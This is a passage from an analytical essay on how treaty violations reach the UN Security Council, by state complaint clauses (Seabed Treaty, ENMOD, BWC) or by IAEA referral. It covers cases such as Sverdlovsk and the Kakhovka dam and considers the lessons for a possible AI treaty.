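# State Complaints and Agency Referrals: Two Ways of Bringing Treaty Violations to the UN Security Council, and the Choice for AI

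## The two routes from a treaty violation to the Security Council

Arms control treaties ban or limit particular weapons, and a government that joins one needs some recourse if it suspects another member of cheating. Few of these treaties have their own court. Several instead provide for taking suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, whose fifteen member states can impose sanctions or authorize force to keep the peace.

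A treaty violation can reach the Security Council by two routes. A complaint clause lets one state party bring a suspected violation by another to the Council on its own initiative. The Seabed Treaty (1971), which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, has such a clause, as do the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) of 1976, which bans manipulating natural processes as a weapon. An agency referral is a report of noncompliance from an international agency. The leading example of such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in bombs. Its board voted on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes this as the first such referral of Iran in twenty years.

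The choice between the routes matters for AI because any treaty limiting advanced AI systems would need to specify who can start noncompliance proceedings and how. If only a rival government can start them, the case will rest on that government's intelligence, and two of the most likely defendants, China and the United States, hold a veto in the Council.

### How the Council votes

The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent seats on the Security Council. The General Assembly, which includes every UN member, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Each of the fifteen members has one vote, and a decision needs at least nine votes in favor.

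On procedural matters nine votes are enough, whoever casts them. On everything else a permanent member can defeat a proposal by voting against it, and this is the veto. The Charter's phrase is "concurring votes", which sounds as though all five had to vote yes. In practice a permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to kill it can abstain, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a short official guide. (In votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain.)

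*Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. France and the United Kingdom have not used the veto since December 1989, so only Russia, the United States and China still use it in practice. Since 2007, China has cast vetoes only alongside Russia. Vetoes have also become more frequent, with 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous twenty-five years.

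Which votes count as procedural therefore matters a great deal to a state with a grievance. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official digest of the Council's practice up to 1954, lists some cases in which permanent members voted against putting an item on the agenda and lost, and nobody claimed that their votes amounted to a veto. A complainant with enough votes will therefore get a hearing, even if the accused is a permanent member.

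Getting the Council to investigate is much harder. In September 1946 it voted on a commission to look into a Ukrainian complaint against Greece, and one permanent member's negative vote blocked it. A more modest proposal in May 1948 would have created a sub-committee to hear evidence about Czechoslovakia. Its supporters argued that the vote was procedural, and so not subject to veto, because the Charter places the creation of subsidiary bodies under the heading "Procedure". Opponents replied that a body which hears evidence is conducting an investigation. Both sides quoted the statement on voting that the great powers had issued at the San Francisco conference of 1945. The Council then had eleven members, and a decision needed seven votes. The sub-committee got nine but still failed, because one of the two votes against it came from a permanent member.

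The Council can vote on whether a matter is procedural, but the San Francisco statement treats that preliminary vote as open to veto too. A permanent member could therefore veto the procedural label and then veto the proposal itself. The United Nations digest lists five occasions when the Council held such a preliminary vote, and on three of them a permanent member's negative vote defeated the procedural label. The tactic failed in 1950, when the Council's president ruled that an invitation to the People's Republic of China was procedural and the ruling stood. A permanent member therefore can't always block the procedural label, but nothing in that early record suggests that a state could count on getting investigators approved over a permanent member's opposition.

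### What the Council can do

Two chapters of the Charter set out the Council's powers over disputes and threats. Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, requires the parties to a dangerous dispute to first try negotiation, enquiry, mediation or other peaceful means. Article 34 allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to one, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. Article 35 allows any UN member to bring such a matter to the Council's attention. The Council can then recommend a procedure or the terms of a settlement, which states can decline.

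The Security Council can use its enforcement powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter only after it determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order states to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with the offender, and it can turn to armed force if those measures fall short. UN members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so a sanctions order binds even the states that argued against it.

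Treaty violations are not among the grounds for action listed in Chapter VII. Even if a state has plainly violated a weapons ban, the Council must decide that the violation threatens the peace before it can impose anything. That is a political judgement as much as a legal one, and it is subject to the veto. So are decisions under Chapter VI, including decisions to investigate. According to Security Council Report, some states at San Francisco fought hard against extending the veto to peaceful settlement. They lost because the great powers would not have joined an organization without it.

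### From suspicion to complaint

The complaint clauses differ in wording, but a case under any of them would run roughly like this:

1. A state comes to suspect a violation, usually through its own observation or intelligence.
2. It consults the suspected state, alone or together with other parties.
3. If the doubts persist, it gathers what evidence it can.
4. It complains to the Security Council.
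5. The Council may investigate, and may then recommend or order a remedy.

Up to the fourth step, a single government may observe the suspected violation, investigate it and make the case against the other state. Other states can help, and the parties to the *Seabed Treaty* may agree on a joint inspection, but the suspected state must consent to the inspection. A neutral examination of the facts usually comes only at the last step, where the veto applies.

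### From inspection to referral

An agency referral starts with people whose job is to look. At the IAEA the sequence is:

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the director general, who heads the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff.
2. The director general passes the report to the governing board, which at the IAEA is a Board of Governors from 35 member states.
3. The board decides whether the state has broken its obligations. This is the noncompliance finding. The board also calls on the state to put matters right.
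4. The board refers the case to the Security Council, and reports it to the General Assembly and the agency's members.
5. The Council may act.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the same process and notes that its last three steps, starting with the board's finding, can happen one after another or all at once. In Iran's case they happened separately. The Express Tribune (2026) dates the noncompliance finding to 12 June 2025, about fifteen months before the referral.

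On paper, the referral process is close to automatic. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, uses the word "shall" at each step. But the board consists of governments, and in practice they choose whether and when to refer.

The permanent members of the Security Council have no veto on the IAEA's board, which settles most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. In September 2026 Russia, China and Niger voted against referring Iran to the Council and lost by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia or China alone could have blocked a substantive Council resolution. Once a case reaches the Council, however, they can use their vetoes. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in 1993 and 2003, and the Council later imposed sanctions. But China and Russia vetoed a draft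 resolution on North Korea's weapons programmes in May 2022, and Russia vetoed another in 2024.

The referral route also depends on national intelligence. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains why in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Inspectors can compare a state's records with what they see at declared sites, but finding a secret site usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency lacks. It therefore accepts information from governments, weighs it against what its inspectors know, and gives the suspected state a chance to explain any inconsistency. Both routes therefore use state-supplied intelligence, but in a referral somebody other than the supplier has a chance to check it before a case reaches the Council.

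The table sets the four treaties side by side.

| Treaty | Who triggers proceedings | Who finds the facts | Who takes the case to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Any state party with doubts | That state, by observation; then the states concerned, by agreed inspection | Any state party |
| BWC (1972) | Any state party | The complaining state; then the Council, if it investigates | Any state party |
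| ENMOD (1976) | Any state party | The complaining state, with a committee of experts if a party asks for one; then the Council, if it investigates | Any state party |
| IAEA Statute (1956) | Agency inspectors, through the director general | Agency inspectors | The Board of Governors |

### What a complaint clause adds to the Charter

Article 35 of the UN Charter allows any UN member to bring a dispute to the Council, and states have used it without relying on arms control treaties. The UN's digest of practice under that article covers a US complaint of January 1968 about North Korea's seizure of the American navy ship *Pueblo*, as well as proceedings on Czechoslovakia later that year and on Northern Ireland in 1969. The negotiators of the 1970s still added a separate clause to their arms control treaties.

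Perhaps they wanted a duty to cooperate. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, pairs the right to request an investigation with an undertaking to cooperate in any investigation that the Council starts. ENMOD has the same pairing, but the Seabed Treaty does not. The duty adds only a little, because UN members have already promised to carry out the Council's decisions. It matters mainly where the Council asks for cooperation without ordering it, or where a treaty party is outside the UN. It also applies only once the Council opens an investigation, which a permanent member can prevent. Nobody has settled what kind of investigation the accused would have to cooperate with, or how it would be run. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) quotes Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, who said in October 2022 that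 the BWC gives no guidance on the type of investigation and that its parties have never worked out procedures for one.

A standard of evidence would be a more useful addition, since Article 35 has none. Under the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (ENMOD, 1976), a complaint "should include all relevant information" and all possible evidence that it is valid. This sets a standard for how complete the evidence should be, but not for how strong. No official screens complaints before they reach the Council, so a weak one gets there as easily as a strong one. At most, the wording gives skeptical Council members a respectable reason to dismiss a weak case.

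The third, the sequence of consultation, looks like the most substantial. The Charter already requires parties to a dispute to negotiate first, but only in general terms. The arms control treaties name particular steps, some of which could establish facts. For example, any ENMOD party can request a committee of experts, which the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, must convene within a month. But only the Seabed Treaty requires consultation before a party goes to the Council. An ENMOD party with "reason to believe" that another is in breach may complain to the Council at once.

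A complaint clause is a modest improvement on Article 35, because a state can allege a breach of the treaty without first showing that the matter might cause international friction. The clause gives the Council no new powers and does not oblige it to use the ones it has. An agency referral changes more, because it brings the Council findings that the accuser did not make and a decision that many governments took together.

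### Three tests for comparing the routes

The most obvious test is the quality of the evidence. This depends on who collected it, whether they had access to the relevant sites, people and records, and whether anyone without a stake in the outcome could check the result. Even true evidence can score badly on this test, for example when a government has excellent intelligence that it cannot show to anybody without exposing a source.

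A decision is politicized when political alignment determines the outcome. A vote by governments is not enough to show this, since both routes end with one, and the Arms Control Association calls even the IAEA's board a political body. The test is whether the same evidence against a different state would have produced the same votes. Nobody can check this directly, but if states repeatedly divide along alliance lines regardless of the strength of the evidence, alignment is the likelier explanation. Selective referral is also evidence of politicization, as when a board's members refer an adversary but only warn an ally for similar conduct.

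Disuse is the failure of states to use a procedure when they have grounds to. No state has ever invoked the complaint clauses of the Seabed Treaty or ENMOD, and only Russia has invoked the BWC's, in 2022. By 2020, according to UNIDIR, the IAEA's director general had brought eight cases to the board, which reported six of them to the Council, two of those for information only. These counts don't establish disuse, because a clause could also go unused if every state obeyed the treaty. To tell obedience from disuse, one has to look for suspicions that states voiced elsewhere, in speeches, intelligence reports or diplomatic meetings, but chose not to take to the Council.

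## The ENMOD Convention and the Seabed Treaty: complaint clauses never used

The same negotiating body in Geneva produced the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD six years apart, each time working from a text the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on. Both times, smaller states doubted that they could detect violations, and during the ENMOD talks they also objected that a permanent member of the Security Council could veto action on a complaint. No state is known to have used either treaty's complaint clause. This could be because states complied, or because smaller states could not detect violations or expected a veto.

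### Watching the ocean floor

In the 1960s, advances in oceanography raised fears that states would install missiles on the seabed. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, describes two rival drafts from 1969. The Soviet draft banned all military uses of the seabed beyond twelve miles from the coast and opened every installation there to inspection by any party that granted the same right in return. The American draft banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet ban would have covered American submarine surveillance systems fixed to the ocean floor, which the United States considered essential to its defense. The United States also argued that nobody could verify a ban on every kind of weapon.

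The United States argued for light verification mostly on the basis of size. Any structure that could handle nuclear devices would be large, and installing it would take a lot of activity that would be hard to hide. A state would gain too little from one or two weapons to risk breaking the treaty for them. Other states would therefore notice a violation, raise it with the violator, and appeal to the Security Council only as a last resort.

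Smaller states were less confident that they would notice a violation, and some wanted a larger role for the UN. The final text lets them ask another state for help. The General Assembly approved it in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2.

Article III of the Seabed Treaty lets any party observe what other parties do on the seabed beyond the twelve-mile zone, as long as it does not interfere. It can use its own equipment, rely wholly or partly on another party's, or go through "appropriate international procedures" at the UN, which the treaty does not describe. If reasonable doubts remain, the doubting state and the state responsible for the activity must consult each other.

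If the consultations fail, the doubting state notifies all the other parties. The states concerned then cooperate on any further checks they agree on, which may include an inspection. Parties in the region and any other party that asks can join in. The state that started the process circulates a report afterwards. If a serious question remains, a party may refer the matter to the Council.

The treaty has a separate procedure for an object with no obvious owner. The state that finds it must ask the other parties, including those in the region, whose it is. If this identifies the owner, the two states consult as usual. Otherwise, the finder may inspect the object after inviting other parties to take part. The treaty allows no other inspection without the agreement of the state responsible.

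An accused state can't block a referral, but it can slow one down by prolonging the talks, since Article III sets no deadlines, or by refusing an inspection. The offer of help also has a weakness. In the 1970s the two superpowers were presumably the states best able to search the deep ocean, and they were also the most likely to put nuclear weapons there. A small state that suspected one of them would probably have needed the other's help, so its evidence would have come from the suspect's main rival.

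### How ENMOD got a committee of experts

ENMOD grew out of the Vietnam War, during which the US military tried to make rain over Laos by seeding clouds. According to Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant?* (2024), a legal study of the convention, the trials achieved little but alarmed the US Senate, which called for a treaty against weather warfare. The United States opened talks with the Soviet Union in 1974. The Soviet government then surprised the Americans by bringing its own draft to the UN.

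That draft was broader than the United States wanted. Alongside exotic techniques, it listed some very old ones, such as burning vegetation and altering rivers to cause floods. In August 1975 the two governments submitted identical drafts that left out the old techniques.

Under the drafts, states would take complaints to the Security Council. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976) summarizes the objections, which came from many delegations. Sweden wanted a guarantee that permanent members would not veto a complaint. It also proposed that the Council treat the opening of an investigation as a procedural matter, which would have reversed the Council's practice in the 1940s. Pakistan pointed out that a single permanent member could block action against a violator. Romania asked what the clause was for, since states could already complain to the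 Council under the UN Charter.

The Netherlands objected that a state would hesitate to complain without conclusive evidence, and that such evidence would be hard to find without an investigation.

Under the drafts, only the Security Council could order an investigation. The Dutch delegation suggested an intermediate body, perhaps a committee of ten or fifteen parties that would decide by majority vote. The UN Secretary-General and a team of experts would establish the facts. The United Kingdom preferred a weaker body and could support one that established facts without passing judgment, provided the complaining state still decided whether to go to the Council.

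The Soviet delegation replied that the Seabed Treaty and the BWC already used the same procedure, and that the Secretary-General should not resolve questions that were partly political. The American delegation expected consultations to settle most disputes. By June 1976, however, the Soviet Union was willing to accept a committee of experts if its role was limited to helping states consult. Canada also asked that a state be able to complain when it had "reason to believe" that another was in breach, and that the complaining state supply all relevant information. The final text includes both of Canada's points. The General Assembly approved the convention that December by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to the United Nations disarmament office.

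### What the committee can do

The annex to the convention sets out how the Consultative Committee of Experts works. The Secretary-General or a representative chairs the committee, and every party, including the one under suspicion, may appoint an expert. The experts can settle procedural questions by majority vote, but they may not vote on matters of substance. Each expert can request information from states and international organizations through the chair. The annex does not oblige anyone to supply that information, and it does not give the committee a right to visit a site.

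At the end, the committee sends the Secretary-General a summary of its findings of fact, which must include all the views and information it received. He passes the summary on to every party. The one-month deadline applies only to convening the committee, so the summary could take years.

Suppose one state accuses its neighbor of causing a drought. The accuser's expert presents rainfall records and evidence of cloud seeding, and the neighbor's expert blames the climate. The committee can't vote on who is right, so its summary will contain both accounts. The summary may still be useful, because a careful reader could see which account has better support, and other governments would have the data. The accuser could also attach it to a complaint as part of the "all possible evidence" that Article V calls for.

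Governments disagreed about how useful the committee would be. Joseph Martin, the American negotiator, called it a genuine advance in a speech printed in the Department of State Bulletin's *United States Discusses Disarmament Issues in U.N. General Assembly Debate* (1977), arguing that it would give every party access to expertise that some might otherwise lack. Italy thought the committee could hardly do its job, because its deliberations were unlikely to affect the Council's decisions. The two views are compatible. The committee partly answers the Dutch objection about evidence, and no permanent member can veto a request for it, but it does not change the Council's procedure. Even the parties' promise to assist the victim of a violation takes effect only if the Council decides that a violation has harmed the victim or is likely to.

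### The record of use

No state has ever made a formal complaint under ENMOD, and the convention has never led to litigation, according to *ENMOD* (2026) by Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They count 78 parties, including every permanent member of the Council except France. Neither their article nor the ICRC's May 2026 factsheet, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, mentions any meeting of the expert committee.

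The parties have also stopped reviewing the convention. They held review conferences in 1984 and 1992. In 2013 the Secretary-General asked whether they wanted a third, but fewer than the required ten said yes.

The evidence for the Seabed Treaty is less direct. FAS reports that review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 all judged the treaty effective. FAS's history of the treaty mentions no referral to the Council, which would have been hard to overlook at those conferences, but it does not explicitly say that there was none. The earlier steps are harder to trace because two governments can consult about a suspicious object without telling anyone else. Such consultations might have resolved concerns without leaving a public record.

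### The Gulf War oil fires

In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to oil wells in Kuwait and polluted the Gulf. Iraq was not a party to the ENMOD Convention, so no state could have brought an ENMOD complaint against it. But the fires exposed a disagreement about what the convention prohibits.

ENMOD covers techniques that change the environment "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The effects must also be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators agreed that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. These thresholds are fairly low, and the harder question is whether setting fire to an oil well manipulates a natural process.

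Jarose describes a disagreement among lawyers over whether ENMOD covered the fires. Laura Edgerton argued in 1992 that it did not, because Iraq was not trying to change the climate. Adam Roberts thought ENMOD was relevant only to damage done by the forces of the environment, not to damage done to the environment. Jarose reads the negotiating record more broadly. In her view, the convention covers any method, however simple, that a state uses to change the environment on purpose, but not environmental damage that is merely a side effect of fighting.

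Governments were split as well. Argentina told a General Assembly committee in October 1991 that the destruction was a clear example of what ENMOD prohibits, and at least three other states took a similar view, while acknowledging that Iraq had not joined the convention. The 1992 review conference agreed that the hostile use of herbicides could violate the convention if it upset a region's ecological balance, but it reached no agreement on other low-technology methods, such as fire. Canada's delegate complained that some states thought the convention covered only herbicides and technologies yet to be invented.

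The Security Council dealt with Iraq without an ENMOD complaint. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, it declared Iraq liable for the damage caused by the invasion of Kuwait, including environmental damage, and created a fund to pay compensation. Because liability followed from the invasion, no claimant had to prove a breach of ENMOD.

### The Kakhovka dam

The Kakhovka dam, on the Dnipro River in southern Ukraine, collapsed in June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it. The collapse is a much better test of the clause because Russia and Ukraine are both parties.

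Jarose concludes that Russia probably violated ENMOD if it destroyed the dam on purpose. The flood affected some 7,300 square kilometres, far above the threshold for widespread effects, and carried oil products and toxic metals into the Black Sea. The case also fits the narrower readings of the convention better than the oil fires do, since the moving water did much of the damage. A skeptic could reply that water behind a dam is not a natural process. During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked whether the convention would cover "dam-busting", but the final text does not mention dams.

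The facts were also in dispute. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Ukraine had sabotaged the dam to distract attention from a faltering counteroffensive, as Firstpost reported. ELIAMEP (2023), a Greek foreign policy institute, found that the available evidence pointed to Russia but was not conclusive. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights organization, later considered wear and tear, Ukrainian shelling, and demolition by Russian forces, the only explanation of the three that would put Russia in breach. It settled on demolition, citing seismic signs of explosions, residents who heard several blasts, and satellite images consistent with a detonation inside the dam.

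The expert committee exists to examine technical questions like this one. Ukraine could have requested the committee, and Russia could not have vetoed the request. The experts could have asked other states for seismic records and satellite images. But a Russian expert could have sat on the committee, and its summary would have had to include the Russian account. The committee would also have had no right to enter the site, which Russian forces held.

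A complaint to the Council offered even less, since Russia could have vetoed an investigation. Ukraine's prosecutors instead opened an inquiry into a possible war crime and "ecocide", according to Firstpost. Legal commentators turned to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which both states have joined. As Lawfare explains, the protocol has a specific rule on attacks against dams, so a lawyer using it does not have to argue about natural processes. ENMOD's one advantage would have been that its ban has no exceptions, unlike the protocol's rule.

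### Obedience or reluctance

There is a good case that the complaint clauses in the two treaties went unused because nobody broke the treaties. Both ban things that governments had little wish to do. The American argument in 1969 was that a seabed installation would be conspicuous and a small one pointless. Jarose finds that US officials had privately concluded that weather modification had limited military use, so they would lose little by giving up the research. No state went on to develop artificial earthquakes or hurricanes as weapons, so if ENMOD covers only methods like these, there has been no violation to complain about.

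On a broader reading of ENMOD, there have been possible violations, but no state has complained. Kakhovka is the clearest example. Jarose also suggests that China may have breached the convention by building military bases on coral reefs in the South China Sea, at the expense of Vietnam, which is a party. That claim is weaker because it treats construction as environmental modification and depends on proof of serious economic harm to Vietnam. In both cases the potential defendant is a permanent member of the Security Council, and Jarose sees no chance that the Council would act decisively against either.

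She argues that a complaint could be worth making anyway, because governments dislike being accused of breaking a treaty and the accusation may rally support for the victim. This is plausible, but a government can make the same accusation in a speech. A formal complaint requires it to assemble evidence and defend a contested definition to get a hearing it could have requested under the Charter, a problem Romania had seen in 1976.

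Obedience is the more likely explanation for the lack of complaints under the Seabed Treaty, since none of the accounts cited here describes even an informal accusation. This evidence is weak, though, because few states were able to look for violations. Obedience also explains why no state complained under ENMOD about earthquakes or hurricanes, but not why none complained about the destruction of the Kakhovka dam. Ukraine publicly treated the destruction as a crime and could have used ENMOD's complaint clause against another party to the treaty, but it pursued the case elsewhere.

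## The Biological Weapons Convention before 2022: Sverdlovsk, Cuba and consultations without findings

The Soviet Union ran a large, secret biological weapons programme for the whole time it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and no state ever took it to the Security Council for this. The convention came into force in 1975, and nobody used its complaint clause until Russia accused Ukraine and the United States in 2022. Compliance can't explain why the clause went unused for so long, though it may well explain the lack of complaints under the Seabed Treaty.

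Two accusations became public in those years. In 1980 the United States asked about an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and in 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping insects on its crops. Consultations produced no finding in either case, although the American suspicion turned out to be right. Cuba's accusation rested on much thinner evidence.

### Articles V and VI

Under Article V, the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems with the convention's objective or application, which they may also do through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces the wording to Article III of the Seabed Treaty. The negotiators borrowed some of the phrasing but left out the verification measures, so Article V does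 not provide for observation of suspicious activities or agreed inspections. Article V is also broader than Article III, since a state can raise a problem without implying that anybody broke the treaty.

Under Article VI, a party that "finds" another in breach may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence and a request that the Council consider it. If the Council investigates, it must tell the parties what it learned. "Finds" is stronger than "reason to believe", the wording Canada later secured in the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). Read literally, "finds" requires the complaining state to reach a conclusion before anyone has visited the suspected site.

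According to Zanders, the arms control lawyer Jozef Goldblat already thought in 1972 that direct consultation under Article V would be redundant between friendly states and useless between hostile ones.

### How independent fact-finding dropped out

An earlier draft, which the United Kingdom introduced in Geneva in July 1969, made the UN Secretary-General responsible for investigations, rather than the Council. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, reprints the text. A state that believed it was the victim of a biological attack would complain to the Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Council. Any other complaint, such as one about secret weapons production, would go straight to the Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked.

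The British attached a resolution for the Council to adopt, which instructed the Secretary-General to prepare to investigate complaints of use without delay. Because the Council would have given its permission once, before anyone knew who would be accused, a permanent member could not have vetoed the investigation of a particular attack. It could still have vetoed the resolution itself or any action on a later report.

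Production was treated differently because British officials doubted that investigating it would achieve much. Even if nobody vetoed an investigation, the evidence could be gone by the time the investigators arrived.

Sweden wanted to go further. In a speech on 9 April 1970, Alva Myrdal, who led its delegation, proposed that states send their complaints to the Secretary-General and that experts automatically investigate suspected production and stockpiling (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting*, 1970). The complaining state would see the results before deciding whether to go to the Council. Myrdal argued that a complaint that began in the Council would be political, and perhaps incriminating, from the first day, and she wanted to keep investigation apart from political judgement. She accepted that the Council might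 be needed later to judge a case and decide on sanctions.

Myrdal did not expect such a system to catch everyone. Swedish calculations for a nuclear test ban had assumed that a one-in-ten chance of exposure would deter a violator, given the political damage of getting caught (the American delegation thought that figure too low). But the fear of exposure deters only if other governments will believe whoever reports the violation. That seems to me the best reason to rely on experts rather than a rival government.

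Five days later, Poland's deputy foreign minister, Józef Winiewicz, replied for the Soviet bloc by introducing a proposal from Hungary, Mongolia and Poland to send every complaint to the Security Council. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Sixty-Fourth Meeting* (1970), he argued that no other UN organ could enforce its decisions, and that the Council could already order any investigation a complaint required, including an on-site inspection. He knew that some delegations disliked the veto, but he preferred to call it a provision for consensus among the major powers and said that nobody had worked out a better system of security.

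This is a good argument for letting the Council decide on sanctions, which Myrdal had already conceded, but it does not explain why the Council should also decide whether an investigation takes place. The later Soviet objection in the ENMOD talks, that such questions were partly political, is stronger. The BWC bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so even after experts have established what a state held, somebody has to judge what it was for.

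The Soviet side largely got its way. According to the United Nations report on the 1971 talks, the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted identical drafts on 5 August, under which complaints would go to the Security Council. The drafts dropped both the Secretary-General's investigations and the ban on use to which Britain had tied them, leaving use to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Sweden and ten other non-aligned states then asked for additions. One addition became the sentence in Article V about international procedures within the UN, which is the closest the final text comes to Myrdal's proposal. That sentence does not specify a procedure or assign a task to any official.

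The UN ambassadors of Poland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia made one more attempt to commit the Council in advance. Their *Letter dated 25 April 1972* (Kulaga, Crowe and Mojsov, 1972) enclosed a draft resolution declaring the Council ready to consider complaints immediately and to take all necessary measures to investigate them. The Council never adopted it. The resolution would have been weaker than the British plan of 1969, because a permanent member could have blocked each investigation as it came up.

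Sweden raised the subject again at the convention's first review conference in 1980 and proposed amending the complaint procedure to separate the two functions, but the Soviet Union resisted. In December 1982 the General Assembly voted 124 to 15, with one abstention, to recommend a special conference to agree on a better compliance procedure (UN General Assembly, *Chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons*, 1982). The conference never met.

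### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The city had a military microbiology facility known as Compound 19. Reports of the outbreak reached the West over the following winter, partly through the Russian émigré press. American intelligence agencies suspected that the facility had released anthrax spores into the air.

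The United States raised the matter with Moscow on 17 March 1980. The timing was awkward because the BWC's first review conference was under way in Geneva and due to end on 21 March, as UNODA notes. The Soviet government answered within days that people had caught the disease from contaminated meat. It considered the outbreak a public health matter unrelated to the convention and turned down American requests to discuss it further.

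The same review conference agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all parties. The United States neither requested one over Sverdlovsk nor complained to the Security Council. It made its accusations elsewhere, and from 1984 the Reagan administration stated outright in its reports to Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the convention.

A complaint looked unattractive because the Soviet Union would have vetoed any investigation. Much of the evidence was also intelligence, which the United States would have had to show to other governments, including the Soviet Union. The evidence was ambiguous too. People can catch anthrax by eating meat from infected livestock, so the deaths alone proved nothing about a weapons programme.

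The meat story still held up in 1988, when Soviet doctors presented a detailed version in the United States, with 96 cases and 64 deaths. They said that 79 of the patients had the intestinal form of the disease, which fits bad meat, and that the other 17 had the skin form. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the United States to renounce biological weapons, had studied the affair for years. He found the account plausible but had no way to check it.

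In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak and that the KGB had admitted this. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. He gave no details of what had happened at the facility.

### What the Meselson team did

Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992, and some of its members returned in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak by comparing an official list of 68 people who had died, interviews with survivors and relatives, gravestones in the cemetery where the city had buried the victims, and doctors' notes. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

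They then mapped where each person had probably been during the working day. Most of the patients had worked or lived in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther south along the same line, the most distant about 50 kilometres away.

The last step was to compare the line with wind records from the city's airport. These showed a steady wind from the north blowing along the strip on Monday 2 April, two days before the first patients fell ill. On the other days shortly before the outbreak, the wind direction did not match the strip.

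Contaminated meat would not produce this pattern. Shoppers take meat home and share it with their families, so one would expect cases to cluster around markets and households and to include some children. None of the 77 was a child. The study concluded that the facility had released an aerosol of spores, probably on that Monday.

Autopsy evidence had already supported the same conclusion. Two local doctors, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had performed autopsies in 1979 and kept tissue samples hidden from the authorities. In 1993, they and their colleagues published *Pathology of Inhalational Anthrax in 42 Cases from the Sverdlovsk Outbreak of 1979*. The damage was concentrated in the lymph nodes of the chest, as happens when people inhale the spores.

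### What access would have settled

Nearly all of this evidence existed by the summer of 1979. If a team had reached the city in March 1980, when the Americans raised the matter, and had been given access to the doctors, families and hospital records, it could probably have established the cause within weeks. Outsiders did not establish it until about thirteen years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

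| Question | Evidence needed | When it existed | When outsiders obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the victims eat the bacteria or inhale them? | Autopsies | Spring 1979 | 1992–93 |
| Did the cases follow the wind? | Victims' locations and wind records | Spring 1979 | 1992–93 |
| Was the facility making weapons? | The facility, its staff and its records | 1979 | Never by inspection |

The third question decides whether there was a breach. An accidental release does not by itself break the convention, which allows work on vaccines and other protection. The 1994 study estimated that the release could have been as little as a few milligrams of spores or as much as nearly a gram. Investigators would have had to enter Compound 19 to learn what the spores were for. Still, an official finding in 1980 that the meat story was false would have left the Soviet government with much to explain and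 given other parties a reason to insist on seeing the compound.

The rejected British draft would not have helped with Sverdlovsk, since nobody had attacked the United States, and a complaint about production would have gone to the Security Council and met a Soviet veto. Under Myrdal's draft, also rejected, the Secretary-General's experts would have begun work without a vote. I suspect the Soviet Union would have refused them entry, but every other party could have seen that it was refusing UN experts.

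### The formal consultative meeting

The parties turned Article V's duty to consult into a procedure at the review conferences of 1986 and 1991. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), another study by Zanders, describes the rules. A party with a concern sends a request to the convention's three depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which look after the treaty's paperwork. They must inform all the parties immediately and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to arrange the formal consultative meeting, which must open within 60 days of the request.

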